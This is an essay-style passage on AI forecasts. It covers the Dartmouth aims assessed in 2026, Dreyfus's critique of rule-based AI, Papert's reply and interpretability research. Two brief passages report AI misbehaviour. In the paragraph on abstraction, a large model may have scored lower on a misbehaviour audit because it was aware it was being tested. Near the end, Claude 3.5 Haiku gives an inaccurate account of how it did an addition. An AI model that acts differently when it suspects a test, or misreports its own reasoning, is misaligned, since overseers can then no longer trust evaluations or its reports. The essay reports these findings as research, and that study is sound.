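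The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, as Armstrong and colleagues note. That is enough for 9,216 characters at eight bits each, or about five pages of text. The digit-reading network described earlier would just have fitted, since its 7,850 numbers take 62,800 bits at eight bits each, but a list of ten thousand English words would not have. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which at eight bits each would fill the memory of about 73 million IBM 701s.

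The authors had a point about logic, since a machine of the 1950s could prove theorems once somebody had written the program. They were almost certainly wrong about language, because no program could have held the necessary vocabulary and facts in such a machine's memory. Minsky made a similar misjudgement in 1961, when he thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match people in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

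Recent evidence gives the proposal more support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published figures on the company's Claude models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), summarises his argument that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a sixth of the previous year's level.

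OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same score for predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Most of the difference therefore came from what OpenAI did with the models afterwards.

The computers of 1955 would still have been too slow. At the IBM 701's 16,000 additions a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 200 trillion years. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and later stages of training. How much an algorithm helps can also depend on the size of the machine. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and finds that some advances help little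 or even do harm on small machines. So researchers with only small computers might have tried the right idea and dropped it.

### The four aims in late 2026

The proposal's first aim was to make machines use language, and they now do. In 1966 an American advisory committee saw no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures its prediction error. According to the figures Kaplan released, the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to answer questions, write code and solve scientific problems.

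Abstraction is harder to check, because the proposal named no test for it. One sign that a learner has formed a concept is that it applies the concept correctly to unfamiliar cases. Kaplan reports that stronger pretrained models generalise better from the training that teaches them how to behave. In an automated audit of four models that went through this later training together, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, which could explain its lower score without a better grasp of the concepts. The aim looks partly met, but this evidence is weak.

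For problems "reserved for humans", the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as strong an example as anyone could ask for. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would sharply limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected value.

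On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. As Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than an ordinary paper. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

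Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the result is the joint work of a person and a machine. By contrast, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Riemann proof is precise enough for any machine to follow, but Torres notes that the checks establish that it is correct without explaining it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas that would explain why the hypothesis is true.

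The last aim was for machines to improve themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says that AI systems are "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves". How much this speeds up research is uncertain. The evaluation organisation METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of publicly available models, found that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Machines now do part of the work of improving machines, which the Dartmouth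 proposers could not demonstrate, but this falls short of the explosion that Good expected by 1978.

A machine could meet all four aims and still fall short of a person on other intellectual tasks, so people continue to forecast human-level AI. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their combined answer as a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. The results of 2026 may well have changed the researchers' minds.

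## Dreyfus's case against describing intelligence in rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the first detailed critique of AI. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's students told him in the early 1960s that computers had made the theories of knowledge he taught obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, which hired Dreyfus to assess the research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon objected strongly to his assessment, but RAND released it in December 1965.

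In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He saw the same early success and later stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation, and slow progress from the start in pattern recognition. He thought all these troubles arose because programs work through explicit facts in separate steps, which people mostly don't do.

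### Three abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus called one of the missing abilities fringe consciousness, the use of information that a person is only dimly aware of. His example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by unconsciously checking one piece after another. If unconscious checking worked that well, he saw no reason for the player to switch to slow, conscious calculation instead of waiting for the best move to occur to him. This is a reasonable doubt about how people play, but it doesn't show that a machine would have trouble. An opponent has at most sixteen pieces, and a program can quickly check whether each has a defender.

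Another ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by first ignoring minor details. The program had twelve operations for changing one logical expression into another. Eight were "essential", such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four were "inessential", such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the operations themselves before running the program. He thought this sorting was the step that took insight, and that only routine work was left for the machine.

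Tolerance of ambiguity is the ability to make a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test. Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers know at once that the "pen" in "the box was in the pen" is a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work this out, and that giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was "utterly chimerical" because people know too many facts to list.

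Dreyfus expected computers to do well at rote association and simple formal systems such as elementary logic. He thought they would make little progress with chess and none with everyday activities such as using language. Significant progress on those activities, he argued, would require "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only prototype was the human brain. He found support in Claude Shannon's suggestion that recognising patterns and translating might need a new type of computer, one that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

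### Four assumptions

Seven years later Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why researchers stayed optimistic when their programs did so little. He found four assumptions behind their confidence:

1. Biological: the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches. Dreyfus answered with evidence from neurophysiology that signals between neurons vary continuously, and that the rate of a neuron's pulses may matter more than any single pulse.
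2. Psychological: the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, even when the thinker is unaware of it. Dreyfus replied that when people's reports of their thinking differed from the program's steps, Newell and Simon simply supposed that the missing steps were unconscious.
3. Epistemological: all knowledge can be formalised, so formal rules can express whatever people understand.
4. Ontological: the world consists of separate facts, each independent of the others and of the situation. Minsky had guessed that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary life. Dreyfus thought no list could be long enough. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the race may turn on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod.

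The epistemological assumption is closest to the Dartmouth conjecture. Dreyfus divided this assumption into two claims: that all non-arbitrary behaviour can be formalised, and that a machine can use the formalism to reproduce the behaviour. The conjecture amounts to much the same claims about intelligence. It doesn't depend on the biological or psychological assumption, because a machine might reproduce an ability by a method that no brain or mind uses.

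Dreyfus used bicycle riding to distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule describes. A rider keeps his balance by steering along a series of curves whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of his speed, so at twice the speed the curves are a quarter as sharp. The rider isn't following this rule, consciously or unconsciously, but it correctly describes what he does. Dreyfus accepted such descriptions for riding a bicycle or for planets orbiting the sun, but he denied that anyone could find them for activities such as conversation, in which the right thing to do depends on the situation.

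### The regress of rules

His main argument for this, which he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that a rule does not determine when it applies. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot". Suppose a program has one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means peppery. It needs a third rule to choose between them, perhaps that "hot" means peppery when the text has mentioned a spicy dish. But a spicy dish can also be too hot to touch, so the program needs yet another rule to recognise such exceptions. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever finish interpreting a sentence.

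People do understand sentences, so for them the regress stops somewhere. Dreyfus thought it stops when the situation makes one reading obvious. A computer is not in a situation in this sense, so its regress has to stop at data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card. He recognised that he also had to show that the world cannot be broken down into such data, so he went on to attack the ontological assumption.

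The regress is a problem for a rule like "if the text is about spicy food, choose 'peppery'", because something has to judge what the text is about. The basic instructions of a computer avoid it, since a circuit that adds two numbers does not need a rule telling it when to add. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect trouble when people try to write down a rule for every context, but it cannot show that no program responds to context correctly. People have to find out whether one can by trying to build it.

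### Why physical laws are not rules for thinking

Dreyfus granted that the nervous system presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate it. But he thought researchers were wrong to find this reassuring. Turing had suggested that there might be complete laws of behaviour even without complete rules of conduct. Dreyfus replied that "behaviour" can mean either the movements of a body or what a person is doing, such as warning a friend. The laws of physics may well govern all the movements without supplying any rule that leads from what a person sees and wants to the decision to give a warning.

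Dreyfus compared the brain to a solution of ions settling into equilibrium. A computer could solve the equations for this process step by step, but the ions do not go through those steps. Similarly, a computer that simulated a chess player's brain would calculate with chemical quantities, and nothing in its program would be about rooks. If obeying physical laws were enough to make a person a Turing machine, he said, planes and boats would be Turing machines too.

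This is a good argument against inferring rules of thought from laws of physics, but it does not refute the conjecture. A complete physical simulation would be a description in the form of a program, and Dreyfus accepted that one was possible in principle. He thought it was impossible in practice, because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. In 1972 he added a physical limit calculated by H. J. Bremermann, that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. At that rate, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹² bits. That is too few to examine 10¹²⁰ possibilities in chess, but it does not rule out simulating a brain, because the limit applies to brains too. A brain of 1.4 kilograms could process at most about 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, less than a trillionth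 of a trillionth of the Earth-sized computer's rate.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, wrote a long and often abusive reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of two recurring fallacies. One was comparing machines with a superhuman person. Dreyfus had complained that a machine betting on horses would have to leave out some possibly relevant facts, and would therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that people also leave things out, and sometimes do worse than other people.

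The "unthinkable fallacy" was to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of it. Dreyfus had argued that a computer would go round in a circle when interpreting a sentence, because the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of the others, and every word would have to be settled before any word could be. Papert replied with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither number can be settled before the other, but solving the equations together gives x = 100 and y = 1. Interpreting a sentence is far harder, but circularity alone does not make it impossible.

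Papert also caught mistakes about computing. Dreyfus had attributed the success of checkers programs partly to their ability to explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. With about seven legal moves in each position, there would be 7²⁰, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences to explore. A program that examined a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years.

Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what one a million times as powerful could do. Later events bore this out. Papert was less perceptive about what would run on the larger machines. He expected intelligence to come from a great deal of knowledge and definable operations on it. He thought the "romantic" researchers who hoped it would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines were as extreme as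 Dreyfus. Modern neural networks, which start with random weights and adjust them in training, are closer to what those researchers had in mind.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the record of the program's games, *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with his 1965 remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

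The wording of his report supports him. According to a blog post from CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, he believed that a computer could not beat even a child. But in the report he said only that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one particular program in 1960. His description may have been out of date by 1965, though, since the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* states that an earlier MIT program could beat amateurs by 1962.

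The game did weaken Dreyfus's claim about chess. He had called attempts to build human-style judgement, such as the evaluation of positions, into programs for games that complex "doomed to failure". Greenblatt had written fifty heuristics into Mac Hack from his own knowledge of chess, and with these rules the program earned a tournament rating of 1400 in 1967. The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) describes this as the level of a good high-school player.

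Mac Hack's win was a single game against Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, as *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was much better evidence of what computers could do in chess. Neither result refuted Dreyfus's claim about everyday life, because chess has fixed rules and a small board on which everything relevant is visible, so a program never has to work out which other facts about the world might matter.

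In their 2014 review of AI predictions, Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but overstated his claims. They were impressed that an outsider to the field had seen so early how much trouble ambiguity would cause. Their judgment seems fair, because researchers did struggle with context and common sense for decades, as he had predicted. But he mistakenly treated the failure of one kind of program as a limit on digital computers.

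### What trained networks show

Neural networks are the best test of the argument because people do not write the networks' rules. Language models can distinguish a playpen from a writing pen, although no programmer has listed the sizes of toy boxes. A model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. At each of its many layers, it uses these numbers to calculate how much each earlier word should affect the current one, then mixes in information from the earlier words in those proportions. By the last layers, the numbers for "hot" are different in "the salsa was too spicy and hot" and "the plate was too hot". The same arithmetic applies to every word, so the model does not need a rule for deciding which rule applies.

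Dreyfus said in 1965 that people usually learn everyday skills from examples and use them without consulting rules. The programs that mastered language also learned it from examples, which favours his criticism of symbolic AI. Researchers who wrote out common sense by hand had much less success. Brey describes the CYC project, which began in 1984 and aimed to record over a million assertions, such as that people normally wear underwear. By 2001 nobody expected it to solve machine translation.

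But these networks run on digital computers, which counts against Dreyfus's 1965 conclusion that progress would have to await a different kind of machine, and Shannon's computer for vague similarities turned out to be a program. Dreyfus's 1972 position holds up better, because he noted that a digital computer could simulate a net of randomly connected neurons and that such a program would not be heuristic. He could therefore have accepted a successful network and kept his argument about rules, but he would have had to give up his forecast about digital computers.

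When neural networks became popular in the 1980s, Dreyfus regarded their basic assumptions as compatible with his view of intelligence. But according to Brey, who draws partly on *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he doubted that such networks would reach human intelligence. A network learns from past cases and has to generalise to new ones as a person would. Someone who has eaten apples only indoors knows that they are also edible outdoors, but almost any knowledge could be relevant to such a judgement. Dreyfus concluded that a network would probably need the complexity of a brain, a humanlike body and something like a human upbringing.

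He was right that small networks would not be enough. But language models learned to use language without a body or a childhood, so neither is necessary for that ability. They needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which suggests that people generalise from less. Programs now answer open-ended questions about a text, interpret images and solve creative problems, all of which were among Brey's examples of what no program could do in 2001.

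In 2025, Roitblat objected that people still set up the problem for a language model, reviving Dreyfus's point about the twelve logical operations. That point is somewhat weaker now than it was in 1965. Newell, Shaw and Simon told their program which operations were essential to a particular kind of problem, whereas the designers of a language model choose a general goal, such as predicting the next word, and training determines which features of a sentence matter.

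### How much people can explain

A network that works without written rules might still contain rules that people can find afterwards. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues looked for them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model's internal calculations. Many of this network's 30 million units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as a particular city. The researchers traced how features affected one another as the model answered a prompt, then checked their account by suppressing some features in the model and seeing whether its answer changed as expected.

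When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. This supports Papert's warning that how people's thinking seems to them is a poor guide to the mechanism behind it. Newell and Simon had relied on what people said about their own thinking, and so had Dreyfus when he argued from the chess player's report.

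The account of addition is a description that serves as an explanation, and the researchers had to discover it in a program that already worked. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. Because the researchers chose the prompts themselves, the share of the model they could explain is probably much smaller than a quarter.
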